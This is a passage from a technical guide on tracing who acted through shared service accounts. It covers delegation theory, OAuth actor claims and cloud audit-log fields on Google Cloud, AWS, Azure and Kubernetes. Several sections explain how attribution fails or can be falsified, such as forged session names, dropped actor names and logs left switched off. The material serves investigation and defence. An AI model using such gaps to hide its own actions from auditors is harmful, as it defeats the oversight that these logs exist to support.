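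British law puts a comparable duty on the registered keeper of a car. When the police ask who was driving at the time of certain offences, the keeper must tell them or face a penalty. A keeper who did not know who was driving, and could not have found out with reasonable diligence, has a defence. To use this defence, a company must also show that it kept no record of who was driving and that not keeping one was reasonable.

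However, Carol may have had no control over what happened. An administrator may have granted a project-wide role that let another forty people use the account without her approval, or someone may have stolen the key from a machine that her group does not manage. In either case, disciplining her for the copy would be unfair and would not deter the person who made it. It might even encourage an engineer with a grudge against her to misuse the account.

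The defence in the motoring law suggests replying that Carol should answer for the state of the account, which is separate from guilt for the copy. She can be asked why an old key still worked, or why she approved sixteen users when six would have been enough. An administrator who overrode her list should answer for that. This version keeps most of the incentive, provided Carol can refuse new users and have credentials replaced.

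A harsh rule also encourages ownership in name only. Sensible engineers will decline ownership, and the company may then assign hundreds of accounts to a manager who has never heard of them. Reviewing 400 accounts every quarter, at 15 minutes each, would take her 400 hours a year, or ten working weeks, so in practice she would approve them without checking them. The company can limit the number of accounts per owner, require each owner to accept in writing, and occasionally ask owners what an account does and who can use it. If nobody will accept an account, the company can consider retiring it after checking what depends on it.

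Making Carol liable for the copy itself would also create a conflict of interest, because she would be helping investigators identify the culprit and could escape blame by persuading them that Alice did it. Even under the milder rule, someone outside her group should run the investigation. If Carol had asked for the old key to be replaced and her director had refused, the investigators should question the director about the refusal.

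## Acting as a service account and acting on a person's behalf

Carol's register could not identify who made the 03:10 copy, but the log entry could have if it had named both ckpt-reader and whoever was using it. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues showed how to describe such requests in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). They set out a theory of who is behind a request that passes through several machines, and built a working system based on it.

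### One identity speaking for another

The theory calls any source of requests a principal, which can be a person, a computer or a group. "Says" covers any request or statement, so "Alice says read the checkpoint" means that Alice is the source of a request to read it. A computer receives only a message, sent over a network connection or signed with a key, and has to determine which principal is its source.

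Principal A speaks for principal B, written A ⇒ B, if we can treat anything A says as if B had said it:

**If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s**

After Alice logs in, the connection from her laptop speaks for her. This relation is one-way, just as a cashier who states a price speaks for the shop but not vice versa.

All sixteen engineers speak for the shared account, so Alice ⇒ ckpt-reader, Ben ⇒ ckpt-reader, and so on. The storage service can derive "ckpt-reader says read the checkpoint" from "Alice says read the checkpoint". In the theory's terms, the attribution gap is that nobody can work back from the account's statement to Alice's, because Ben's request would have produced the same result.

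Lampson and colleagues considered giving a group one secret key that every member could use, much as several engineers can use a service account's key file. This would save a step in checking requests, but removing a member would mean giving everyone who remained a new key. Their system instead used a separate certificate for each member. A member such as Alice then makes requests in her own name, and the recipient checks that she belongs to the group, so the log can identify her.

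### Quoting Alice and acting for her

Suppose the company also runs a deployment service, called deployer, which installs models on test machines when engineers ask it to. It sends the storage service a request with a note that Alice wants the checkpoint. In the theory, deployer is quoting Alice:

**deployer | Alice says s** means **deployer says that Alice says s**

Lampson and colleagues point out that a statement attributed to Alice may not be hers, because whoever quotes her could be mistaken or lying. An assistant who tells a bank that her manager wants to transfer money could also be mistaken or lying.

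Acting for Alice requires her consent. The theory writes the combined identity as "deployer for Alice", and two statements establish it:

1. Alice says (deployer | Alice ⇒ deployer for Alice)
2. deployer | Alice says (deployer | Alice ⇒ deployer for Alice)

Alice first agrees that when deployer quotes her, it speaks for the combined identity "deployer for Alice", and deployer then accepts. The storage service can now grant access to that identity without granting it to either Alice or deployer alone.

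However, Alice does not sign each later request, so until her consent expires, deployer can attribute requests to her that she never made. Lampson and colleagues suggested a lifetime of about 30 minutes, after which the program must ask her to renew. A record of "deployer for Alice" therefore shows that she had recently authorised deployer to act for her, but not that she asked for this checkpoint.

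Consent that expires quickly is also awkward for a training job that runs for weeks. The researchers proposed that a continuously available program could renew the consent for her, but had not worked out the details. They showed that the rest of the theory was practical. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, by Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, describes an operating system that checked credentials by these rules and was efficient enough for "a substantial user community".

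### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

OAuth is a widely used set of standards for giving programs limited access through tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another at an authorization server, which checks tokens and issues new ones.

The standard distinguishes two ways Alice could use ckpt-reader's rights. Under impersonation, a service that receives the token cannot distinguish her from ckpt-reader. Other parts of the identity system may have information showing that she is impersonating it, but the standard does not require this. Under delegation, she keeps her own identity, and the token shows that she is acting for ckpt-reader.

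A token contains labelled pieces of information called claims. With the expiry time and other routine claims left out, a delegation token for Alice could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ckpt-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "alice" }
}
```

The outer "sub" claim names the subject, the identity being acted for, and the "act" claim names the actor. In the 1992 notation this is roughly "Alice for ckpt-reader". An impersonation token would have no "act" claim. Even when a program requests a token with both names, the authorization server may decide whether to issue one.

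A token can identify the person as either the actor or the subject. When an AI agent works for Alice, the design in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) keeps her as the subject and names the agent under "act". An investigator who expects to find the person in the same place in every token will misread some of them.

Now suppose Alice passes her token to deployer, which exchanges it for a new one to use with the storage service:

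```
{
  "sub": "ckpt-reader",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deployer",
    "act": { "sub": "alice" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim names the current actor, and the most deeply nested one names the earliest. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". The storage service may therefore log Alice's name, but it may not refuse the request on the grounds that the company suspended her an hour ago. The authorization server or deployer would have to stop her at an earlier step.

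One reason for this rule is that the storage service usually cannot check how Alice's name got into the token. But some organisations want to use the earlier names, for example to reject any request that has passed through an unapproved program. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for building, preserving or validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. Their draft proposes such rules, but it is a work in progress, not a standard.

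### What Google Cloud calls impersonation

When Alice uses a short-lived token to "impersonate" ckpt-reader on Google Cloud, the log entries for her actions generally name both the service account and the identity that created the token. This is closer to what Jones and colleagues call delegation. If Alice uses the account's key file instead, the log entries do not name her, which matches their definition of impersonation.

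A provider's use of the word therefore does not show whether the log records the caller's name. Even when the log includes the name, someone else may have used a copy of the caller's token.

### Who vouches for each name

In the nested token, Alice started the request, deployer passed it on, and ckpt-reader supplied the rights. The three names have different support:

| Name in the token | Support for it | How it could mislead |
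|---|---|---|
| ckpt-reader | The authorization server issued a token with this account's rights | An intruder or a dishonest administrator controls the server |
| deployer | The server checked deployer's credential during the exchange | Someone else has a copy of that credential |
| alice | The server copied the name from the earlier token | Someone took over Alice's session, or deployer presented a token from another request |

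Alice's name has the weakest support because the authorization server did not check her credential during the exchange. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, warns against assuming that the current issuer has independently authenticated earlier actors just because a reissued token contains their names. This mistake is easy to make because the server's signature covers the whole token, but the signature shows only that the server issued this list of names and that nobody has altered it since.

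The signature on a nested token binds the names in it together, but it cannot show that the list is complete, because the server can include only the actors it knows about. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* claims more than this, describing the result as a "complete, cryptographically bound delegation trail".

Everyone in the chain also depends on the authorization server. Lampson and colleagues noted that an authority trusted to identify Alice's connections can speak for Alice, since it could certify one of its own connections as hers. An administrator with full control of the server could issue a token naming any of the sixteen engineers.

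### Missing and false names

The simplest way for deployer to lose Alice's name is to request a new token instead of exchanging the one she sent. It can do this if it has its own permission to use ckpt-reader. The new token will contain the names of ckpt-reader and deployer but not Alice's, just as it would for a scheduled job that no engineer had requested. A programmer may set this up with no dishonest intent, because using deployer's own permission can be easier. The company can remove that permission, so that deployer can use ckpt-reader only by exchanging an engineer's token. Scheduled jobs would then need a separate account.

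A name may also be missing deliberately, because the draft by Prasad and colleagues lets the authorization server disclose only some of the actors, or none, to protect privacy. The tokens still carry an identifier that stays the same from the first step to the last, which could help investigators find matching records elsewhere.

Putting the wrong name in the token takes more effort. Suppose an intruder controls deployer while it holds one token that names Alice and another that names Ben. The intruder can exchange Ben's token for a new one that neither engineer requested. The authorization server issues the new token in Ben's name because Ben's old token and deployer's credential are both valid. The standard requires the server to validate each token it receives, but not to check that Ben wanted this particular action. The optional "may_act" claim can restrict who may act under a token,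 but it would not help here because deployer is supposed to be allowed.

One remedy is for every party to sign its own step. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents, each intermediary uses its own key to sign a record of who delegated to whom and for what purpose. A step that would widen the permissions fails verification. Prasad and colleagues offer a similar option in their "verified" chains, which add a signed proof from each actor to the "declared" chains that rely on the authorization server's statement.

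If Alice signs the first step with a key that only she controls, an intruder in deployer cannot forge a delegation from her. The intruder can still start a chain that omits her, because *AIP* lets systems as well as people start chains. The intruder can also misuse a genuine delegation within its limits. If Alice authorised deployer to read any checkpoint that afternoon, her signature does not show which one she wanted. She could sign a separate request for each file and destination, but that would interrupt her constantly.

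*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, a signed record of which issuer added each actor to the token. An investigator could then see which issuer added Alice's name and judge whether to trust it. Most companies don't yet have such evidence. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, found no widely deployed token format with an explicit delegation chain that a recipient can verify cryptographically.

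### How far to trust a recorded name

Without other evidence, a recorded name is only as reliable as the least trustworthy party that could have falsified it unnoticed. If the deployer account adds Alice's name in an unsigned note, anyone who controls that account could have falsified it. If the record must instead include Alice's signature on the exact request, only someone able to use her key could have produced it.

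The formula for the strength of an attribution gives the same answer. Suppose that, in suspicious cases like the 03:10 copy, deployer supplies the right engineer's name 80% of the time and otherwise supplies one of the other fifteen at random. If the log contains Alice's name, L is 80% divided by 1.33%, or 60, and the probability that she made the request is 60/75, or 0.8. This equals deployer's accuracy, and even a perfectly reliable authorization server would not raise it.

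Evidence that the deployer account could not have written can raise Alice's probability. The record of her laptop on the company network has an L of 30. If that record is independent of the name in the log, the combined L is 1,800 and her probability is about 0.99. But an intruder who wanted to blame an engineer would have reason to choose one who was online at the time, and then the two pieces of evidence would not be independent.

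Signatures are better at preventing forgery than omission. A program that cannot forge a person's signature may still be able to act without naming that person, so a log entry that names only programs is weak evidence that no person was involved.

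## How cloud audit logs record the person behind a service account

An engineer can act as ckpt-reader in several ways. Depending on the method, her name may appear in the cloud provider's log entry for every file she reads, only in an entry from months earlier, or nowhere. The extracts below are fictional and shortened, but they use the providers' real field names. In most of them, ckpt-reader reads a checkpoint called step-90000.

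### Google Cloud: a downloaded key

If Alice uses the old key file, the entry looks like this:

```
"methodName": "storage.objects.get",
"resourceName": ".../objects/step-90000",
"authenticationInfo": {
  "principalEmail": "ckpt-reader@train.iam.gserviceaccount.com",
  "serviceAccountKeyName": ".../keys/c71e04"
}
```

The principalEmail field identifies the account that made the request, and serviceAccountKeyName identifies the key. Creating a key produces a separate entry, which in Google Cloud's example contains the email address of the person who created it. If Dan created this key for the earlier project, investigators can identify him from the logs, but not the people he gave the key to.

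The key's identifier still shows how the user obtained access. If only Dan, Alice and two colleagues ever had this key, and nobody stole it or passed it on, there are four candidates instead of sixteen. The laptop evidence then raises the probability that Alice was the user to about 0.91 instead of 0.67.

### Google Cloud: a short-lived token

If Alice uses a short-lived token instead, her name generally appears in a field called serviceAccountDelegationInfo:

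```
"authenticationInfo": {
  "principalEmail": "ckpt-reader@train.iam.gserviceaccount.com",
  "serviceAccountDelegationInfo": [
    { "firstPartyPrincipal": { "principalEmail": "alice@example.com" } }
  ]
}
```

Google Cloud can also create a log entry when it issues the token. The entry records the method name GenerateAccessToken, Alice's address as the caller, and ckpt-reader's address as the account she requested a token for. However, it is a Data Access log, a category that Google Cloud leaves off by default for most services. According to Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging*, a company can enable these logs only for the whole Identity and Access Management (IAM) service or for every service, not for the token-issuing service alone.

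The record of issuing the token is useful even when the entry for the read contains Alice's name, because it shows tokens that she requested but has not visibly used. Such records also cover other ways of obtaining access. For example, an engineer can use the SignBlob method, which signs data with the service account's key, to create a link that lets anyone who has the link download a checkpoint for a limited time. The SignBlob entry may then be the best evidence of who created the link.

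Searching for a person's email address can also miss entries. According to Google Cloud's *AuditLog* reference, the log sometimes omits the address for privacy reasons. For people who sign in through another organisation's login system, the log uses a different field, principalSubject.

### Google Cloud: an account attached to a machine

Alice might instead read the checkpoint from a shell on a training machine to which an administrator has attached ckpt-reader:

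```
"authenticationInfo": {
  "principalEmail": "ckpt-reader@train.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
},
"requestMetadata": {
  "callerIp": "10.0.4.17",
  "callerSuppliedUserAgent": "google-api-python-client/1.4.0"
}
```

The pipeline running on the same machine could produce an identical entry. The network address in callerIp may identify the machine, and an address outside the company would suggest someone had taken a token from the machine. For a machine without an external address, Google Cloud shows the internal address only if the machine and the storage belong to the same organisation or project, and otherwise substitutes "gce-internal-ip". The user agent, which describes the program that made the request, is weaker evidence because the program supplies it and nobody checks it.

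Two earlier log entries can identify a person. When someone creates a machine that runs as ckpt-reader, Google Cloud logs that person's email address and the service account together. It also logs the use of actAs, the permission that lets someone attach the account. These entries identify whoever set up the machine, who may have done so a year before the copy. If an automated pipeline created the machine, they contain the pipeline's account instead.

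Google Cloud also logs changes to the list of people who may use the service account. With enough of these entries, investigators can work out who had access on the night of the copy, even if an administrator has since removed someone.

### Google Cloud: a service acting for someone

Alice might instead ask one of Google's own services to move the data for her. Such a service acts through a service agent, a service account that Google manages. Investigators would find the agent's address in principalEmail. Some agents add a field called serviceDelegationHistory, which contains the person or account that created the job, the agent that carried it out, the service the agent belongs to and the job's identifier:

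```
"serviceDelegationHistory": {
  "originalPrincipal": "user:alice@example.com",
  "serviceMetadata": [ { "serviceDomain": "bigquery.googleapis.com" } ]
}
```

Google Cloud's example involves BigQuery, its data analysis service. The company would need to check whether the services it uses provide this field. The field would not help with the 03:10 copy, because ckpt-reader is the company's own service account, not a service agent.

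### A chain that ends in a named engineer

Glean sells workplace search software that can run inside a customer's own Google Cloud project. Its engineers sometimes need administrator access to that project. They used to act under a shared service account, so the customer could not see which engineer had done what. Glean's *Elevated access via impersonation* describes the replacement:

1. An engineer requests access, and a manager or the on-call lead approves it.
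2. The engineer gains the right to impersonate a central Glean account reserved for that customer, typically for one hour and for at most three.
3. The central account impersonates the administrator account in the customer's project.

The customer's log then contains all three identities. With the addresses shortened, Glean's published sample looks like this:

```
"principalEmail": "glean-admin@customer-project...",
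"serviceAccountDelegationInfo": [
  { "firstPartyPrincipal": { "principalEmail": "glean-admin-877c...@..." } },
  { "firstPartyPrincipal": { "principalEmail": "named-engineer@glean.com" } }
]
```

The engineer comes last in the list, although she acted first. Google Cloud guarantees that the list follows "the original ordering of the identity delegation events", which a reader might take to mean that she comes first. Looking for an address that belongs to a person is safer than relying on position in the list.

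With this arrangement, the customer can trace an outsider's action to an individual if it has enabled the relevant logs. This still depends on Glean's controls, because the central account has permanent permission to impersonate the customer's administrator account. A program already running as the central account could therefore act without any engineer's name appearing in the logs. Glean also keeps the approval records, so the customer would have to ask for them to find out why the engineer needed access.

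### AWS: three labels for a session

On AWS, a role is an identity with permissions that people and programs can take on for a limited time. (On Google Cloud, a role is only a bundle of permissions.) Taking on a role is called assuming it, and it gives the user temporary credentials for a session. If ckpt-reader were an AWS role and Alice assumed it, an entry in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, might contain this:

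```
"eventName": "GetObject",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": ".../assumed-role/ckpt-reader/debug-42",
  "accessKeyId": "ASIA7Q2EXAMPLE"
}
```

The log entries for calls Alice makes after assuming the role don't include her name. AWS's documentation describes the identity in these entries as "Role identity only (no user)". If she logged in with her own AWS user account, her name is in the separate entry for assuming the role. That entry also contains the identifier of her temporary credentials, ASIA7Q2EXAMPLE, so investigators can match it to the later calls.

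Matching takes a lot of work when people use roles to assume other roles, possibly across several AWS accounts (an AWS account is a container for a customer's resources, not one person's login). If Alice comes from a different AWS account, the log in the role's account contains her account number and an internal identifier instead of her name. AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* (2021) describes the system customers previously had to build, which used several small programs and a database to compare credentials across many logs.

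Three labels can make it easier to trace a session to a person. Alice chooses the session name, debug-42 in the extract, when she assumes the role. Session tags are pairs such as team=training, which administrators can use to decide what a session may do. The source identity, which AWS introduced in April 2021, is a text value that identifies the person or application behind the session.

| | Session name | Session tags | Source identity |
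|---|---|---|---|
| In the entry for assuming a role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In entries for later actions | Yes | No | Yes, for most actions |
| When Alice assumes a second role | She chooses a new one | Only tags marked "transitive" carry over | Carries over unchanged |

A session name is weak evidence of who acted unless the company restricts it. Alice could call her session "ben". Nickolas Sharp, an engineer who stole data from his employer, altered session names to implicate colleagues. An administrator can add the sts:RoleSessionName condition to a role, for example to require each engineer to use their own username as the session name. However, if Alice uses that role to assume a second one, the condition on the first role does not control the name she gives the second session.

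### How source identity works

Suppose Alice sets her source identity to "alice" when she assumes ckpt-reader. The entry for the read then contains it:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": ".../assumed-role/ckpt-reader/debug-42",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "alice" }
}
```

She cannot change the value during the session. If she uses ckpt-reader to assume a second role, ckpt-archive, AWS also logs her actions under that role with "alice". If she tries to supply "ben" when she assumes ckpt-archive, AWS denies the request. Investigators therefore don't need to match entries from one role to the next.

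A company can make source identity compulsory through the role's trust policy, which sets out who may assume the role. The statement below omits the line that lists those people:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": [ "sts:AssumeRole", "sts:SetSourceIdentity" ],
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "sts:SourceIdentity": "${aws:username}" }
}
```

AWS replaces the expression ${aws:username} with the caller's username, so Alice can assume the role only if she gives "alice" as her source identity. The condition has to cover sts:AssumeRole as well as sts:SetSourceIdentity, because a request without a source identity doesn't need the sts:SetSourceIdentity permission and could otherwise succeed.

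Many companies have employees sign in to AWS through the company's own login system. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains how that system can send the source identity when an employee signs in, so that she does not choose it herself. One of its example policies accepts only the values "Saanvi" and "Diego". Such a list works if the login system supplies the value, but if engineers could type it themselves, Saanvi could enter "Diego" and the policy would accept it.

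A request to move from one role to another fails unless the first role has permission to set a source identity and the second role's trust policy allows this. The trust policy can also check the existing value with the aws:SourceIdentity condition.

### The limits of source identity

The most important limit is that AWS does not control the value of the source identity. In AWS's 2021 walk-through, a user called user_1 assumes a role and sets the source identity to "Admin". The user then lists some roles, assumes a second role and lists some policies, and the log entries for these three actions contain "Admin" but not "user_1". An investigator who saw only these entries would need the first one to find the user. The example is harmless, but it shows that a permanent label can be uninformative or false.

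AWS documents several other limits:

- CloudTrail does not capture the source identity when an AWS service carries out an action on behalf of an employee. If Alice asks a service to copy the checkpoint for her, her label may be missing from the service's entry.
- Nobody can use the AWS web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity to be set at that point. Engineers have to use the command line or a program instead. A company may be tempted to create an unrestricted role for people who prefer the console, which would let them avoid the requirement.
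- Once a company's login system sends source identities, every role connected to that system must permit them. Otherwise employees cannot assume the role at all. AWS suggests setting up a second connection to the login system if the company does not want to update every role.
- The value must have between 2 and 64 characters and cannot contain spaces, so a company may have to use a staff number or username instead of a full name.

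Source identity is also little help in identifying who used a role attached to a machine. If Alice opens a shell on the machine and uses its credentials, CloudTrail records the role and, normally, the machine's identifier as the session name. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists a field, ec2RoleDelivery, which shows that the credentials came from the service that supplies them to programs on the machine. The pipeline's own reads are recorded the same way, so these fields don't distinguish them from Alice's.

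AWS has another method that relies less on what the user supplies. An application can get a user identifier from IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for managing employees' access, and attach it to a role session. According to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*, CloudTrail then records the identifier in a field called onBehalfOf, and investigators can look it up in the staff directory. Alice cannot simply type Ben's name, because the identifier comes from IAM Identity Center. But the application has to support this method, and not all AWS services log the field, so a company should test it with its storage service before relying on it.

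CloudTrail has a field, invokedByDelegate, for outside vendors with temporary access to a customer's AWS account. It contains the vendor's account number but not the name of the vendor's employee. The customer would have to ask the vendor for the name, whereas a Glean customer can find it in its own log.

### Microsoft Azure: storage keys and managed identities

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, lets people and programs read stored files with several kinds of credential. The simplest is an account key, a secret that gives access to everything in a storage account (Azure's term for a group of stored files and their settings). A read with one of these keys might produce this entry:

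```
"operationName": "GetBlob",
"identity": {
  "type": "Account Key",
  "tokenHash": "key1(5RTE343A...)"
}
```

The tokenHash field contains a fingerprint (hash) of the credential, which shows which key the caller used. Callers can also use a shared access signature (SAS), a credential that grants limited access to particular files. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* warns that keys and SAS tokens "provide no means of auditing individual identities". A company that still uses SAS tokens can give each engineer a different one and record which hash belongs to whom. The hash in the log will then identify the engineer who received the token, although she may have shared it. For companies that want to know who did what, Microsoft recommends moving to Microsoft Entra ID, its identity service, and blocking keys and SAS tokens.

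A managed identity is an Entra identity for a program or machine whose secrets Azure manages, so no engineer needs to handle a password or key. If ckpt-reader were one, the entry might look like this:

```
"operationName": "GetBlob",
"callerIpAddress": "10.0.4.17:50112",
"identity": {
  "type": "OAuth",
  "requester": { "objectId": "7c1fe2..." }
}
```

The objectId identifies ckpt-reader. If Alice had used her own login, the entry would probably also contain her username. Microsoft does not log a username for user-assigned managed identities, the kind that several machines can share. An engineer with a shell on one of those machines can request a token for ckpt-reader, and the log won't distinguish her reads from the pipeline's.

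The storage log can still show how much someone downloaded. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists fields for the size of each response and the range of bytes requested, which investigators could use to tell whether the caller downloaded all 600 GB of the checkpoint or only the first few gigabytes. The tokenHash can also show that several reads used the same token.

Entra logs sign-ins by managed identities separately, recording when a machine obtained a token and for which service. The sign-in report combines similar events into one row, which investigators have to expand to see when each one occurred. Microsoft's *View update and sign-in activities for Managed identities* notes that the report leaves out the network address because the requests originate inside Azure. The address in the storage log would therefore be more useful for the 03:10 copy. Azure's activity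 log also records who changed a managed identity or its permissions, which helps show who had access.

### Microsoft's linked sign-in identifiers

Microsoft made another tool, linkable token identifiers, generally available in July 2025 (Microsoft, *Strengthen identity threat detection and response with linkable token identifiers*, 2025). Every Entra access token contains these identifiers, which also appear in some of Microsoft's logs. All tokens that derive from one interactive sign-in share a session identifier, and each token also has its own unique token identifier.

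Suppose an intruder steals a token from Alice's browser, then reads her email and deletes files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Investigators can find the session identifier in the sign-in log and search for it in the email and SharePoint logs. This groups everything the intruder did in that session.

This doesn't yet work for a checkpoint in Azure storage. As of August 2026, Microsoft listed only five sources for the identifiers: the Entra sign-in logs and the logs of Exchange Online, Microsoft Graph, SharePoint Online and Teams.

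Adding storage to the list would not solve the problem for managed identities either, because Entra generates the session identifier when a user signs in interactively, and a machine gets its token without a person signing in. Microsoft publishes a query that matches token identifiers in the Graph log with several sign-in logs, including the one for managed identities. For a token that belongs to ckpt-reader, the query would find ckpt-reader's own sign-in, which no person performed.

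### Kubernetes: impersonation and pod tokens

A Kubernetes audit log covers requests to Kubernetes itself, so it would not contain a read from a cloud storage bucket. Suppose instead that ckpt-reader is a Kubernetes service account that reads a stored password, called ckpt-store, which gives access to the checkpoints. If Alice has permission to impersonate ckpt-reader, the entry contains both names:

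```
"verb": "get",
"objectRef": { "resource": "secrets", "name": "ckpt-store" },
"user": { "username": "alice" },
"impersonatedUser": {
  "username": "system:serviceaccount:training:ckpt-reader"
}
```

Kubernetes authenticates Alice, checks that she may impersonate ckpt-reader, and then applies ckpt-reader's permissions to the request. Her name therefore comes from her own login, which makes it stronger evidence than an AWS source identity that she typed herself.

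Programs on Kubernetes run in pods, each of which contains one or more running programs. Kubernetes normally gives a pod a short-lived token for its service account and binds the token to that pod, so that the token stops working after someone deletes the pod. Recent versions also log which pod the token belongs to:

```
"user": {
  "username": "system:serviceaccount:training:ckpt-reader",
  "extra": {
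    "authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-name": ["eval-7f9c"],
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/node-name": ["gpu-12"],
    "authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id": ["JTI=5b1e..."]
  }
}
```

Investigators can tell from this that the request used the token of pod eval-7f9c, running on machine gpu-12. If two pipelines share ckpt-reader, investigators can also tell which pipeline's token was used. But someone could have copied the token out of the pod or opened a shell inside the pod. Kubernetes logs the request to open the shell under the engineer's own name, but it doesn't log the commands she types there.

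Alice can also ask Kubernetes for a token for ckpt-reader and use it from her laptop. The log entries for requests she makes with the token contain ckpt-reader's name but not hers. However, recent versions of Kubernetes record the token's identifier both when they issue the token and when someone uses it. Investigators can match the two records and find that Alice requested the token, as long as the log covers both events.

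### Logs that nobody switched on

The 03:10 entry exists only because the company had switched on logging for file reads. Google Cloud's storage service does not log them by default. AWS classes them as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer enables them. On Azure, an administrator has to create a diagnostic setting that includes the StorageRead category. A company that runs its own Kubernetes system gets no audit log until an administrator writes a policy specifying what to record. Switching on logging after the copy will not recover the missing entry.

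Some entries are also deleted too soon. By default, Google Cloud keeps Data Access entries, including file reads, for 30 days, but keeps administrative changes for 400 days. Two months later, an investigator may be able to find out who attached ckpt-reader to a machine but not whether anyone read a checkpoint. If someone attached the account two years ago, that entry will be gone too. AWS's free event history covers 90 days and does not include file reads. To keep a record of file reads, the company has to store the logs itself.

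Cost is the main reason for leaving these logs off. If 1,000 training machines each read ten files a minute, and each log entry takes up two kilobytes, they would produce 14.4 million entries, or about 29 GB of logs, a day. Within three weeks, the logs would take up as much space as the stolen checkpoint. Microsoft acknowledges that its searchable log service may be expensive for busy storage accounts, and suggests that companies that search their logs only occasionally keep them in ordinary storage and query them there with a separate tool.

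A company can save more by storing checkpoints separately from training data and logging reads of the checkpoints only. Training jobs may read millions of small data files a day, but far fewer checkpoints. Logging checkpoint reads costs little compared with training the model.

### The routes compared

This table assumes the log is intact. "Yes" means investigators can find a person's name or identifier, although someone else may have used that person's login.

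| Route to the account | Fields recorded | Is a person named? | What the company must enable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: downloaded key | principalEmail, serviceAccountKeyName | No, only the key's creator in an earlier entry | Data Access logs for storage |
| Google Cloud: short-lived token | principalEmail, serviceAccountDelegationInfo | Yes, in general | Data Access logs for storage, and for IAM to record the issuing of tokens |
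| Google Cloud: attached to a machine | principalEmail, callerIp | No, only whoever attached the account, in an earlier entry | Data Access logs for storage |
| Google Cloud: service agent | serviceDelegationHistory | Yes, for some agents if a person created the job | Logs for the service that the agent uses |
| AWS: role without source identity | Role, session name, accessKeyId | Only by matching the entry for assuming the role | Data events for storage |
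| AWS: role with source identity | sourceIdentity | Yes, if the company controls the value | Data events, and a condition in the trust policy |
| AWS: role attached to a machine | Role, session name, ec2RoleDelivery | No | Data events for storage |
| AWS: identity-enhanced session | onBehalfOf | Yes, by identifier, where the service logs it | IAM Identity Center, a suitable application and data events |
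| Azure: account key | tokenHash | No | Diagnostic setting for StorageRead |
| Azure: SAS token | tokenHash | Only through the company's own table of tokens | Diagnostic setting for StorageRead |
| Azure: managed identity | objectId, callerIpAddress | No | Diagnostic setting for StorageRead |
| Kubernetes: impersonation | user, impersonatedUser | Yes | Audit policy |
| Kubernetes: token requested by an engineer | user, credential-id | Yes, by matching the entry for the token request | Audit policy that covers token requests |
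| Kubernetes: token bound to a pod | user, pod-name, node-name | No | Audit policy |

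## Interactive use of workload credentials and how to prevent it

In most of the ways a cloud log can fail to name a person, an engineer is using credentials that the company issued to a program. This is interactive use of workload credentials, meaning that a person directs the session instead of the program. If a company could prevent it completely, a log entry for ckpt-reader would mean that either the pipeline or an intruder had made the request. Investigators would no longer need to ask which engineer had used the credentials, although an engineer might still have told the pipeline what to do.

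### What counts as interactive use

Suppose Alice opens a shell on a training machine to find out why a job has stalled. If she only reads the error messages stored on that machine, she has not used the ckpt-reader account. Interactive use begins when she runs a command that fetches the account's token and uses it to read a checkpoint. A record that she opened a shell therefore shows only that she could have used the account.

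A notebook is a document in which an engineer types a few lines of code, runs them, looks at the result and types some more. Companies often run notebooks on a server with a service account attached. When Alice works in one of these notebooks, she is using the service account interactively, because the server runs whatever she types. This is true even though the server holds the credentials and is working as designed. If she later schedules the finished notebook to run every night, those runs are an ordinary workload.

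Suppose Alice edits a pipeline job so that it copies one extra file, then removes the command the next day. The effect may be the same as typing the command in a shell, but she did not direct a session. The job ran her command unattended, as it runs the rest of its code. If this counted as interactive use, it would be hard to say which code changes did not. It is better to leave such edits outside the definition and control them separately, by reviewing changes.

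A script that Alice starts by hand is harder to classify, because whether running it is interactive use depends on how much she can choose when she starts it. If the script always tests the newest checkpoint, she chooses only the time. If it accepts any file and any destination, she can use it to do much of what she could do in a shell, so running it is interactive use.

### Why engineers do it

Engineers often debug a job under its own account so that they have exactly its permissions. They may need a dozen attempts to fix one fault, changing a setting before each.

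Other reasons come from the company's procedures. If a request for personal access to the checkpoints takes three days, and a shell on the training machine already provides that access, an engineer with a deadline will use the shell. Her own login may also fail, for example because she has lost the phone she uses as a second factor. Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* lists faster maintenance and debugging as motives, and warns that engineers can gain privileges beyond their personal roles. Service accounts usually have elevated privileges, according to PCI SSC's glossary. Engineers therefore have a reason to use them when a company strictly limits personal accounts but leaves service accounts open.

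Engineers keep using workload credentials interactively out of habit. A two-year-old troubleshooting guide may begin with loading the key file, and new engineers follow it because it works. Rewriting the guide and answering access requests within an hour may prevent more interactive use than a technical block, which engineers with work to finish will try to get around.

### OWASP's entry on human use

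OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, included "Human Use of NHI" in its 2025 list of ten risks from non-human identities (NHIs), which include service accounts and API tokens (credentials that let one program call another). As Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10* summarises the entry, when people use these identities for manual tasks, their actions can look like a program's. This weakens auditing and can hide careless or dishonest employees, as well as attackers.

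The OWASP entry's examples include an administrator who uses a service account's credentials, a developer who runs commands with them, a team that shares an API token, and an attacker who uses a machine identity to keep access to a system after breaking in. OWASP recommends giving people their own identities, monitoring what machine identities do, and educating developers and administrators. It also recommends access controls that consider the context of a request, which could include the device or location it comes from.

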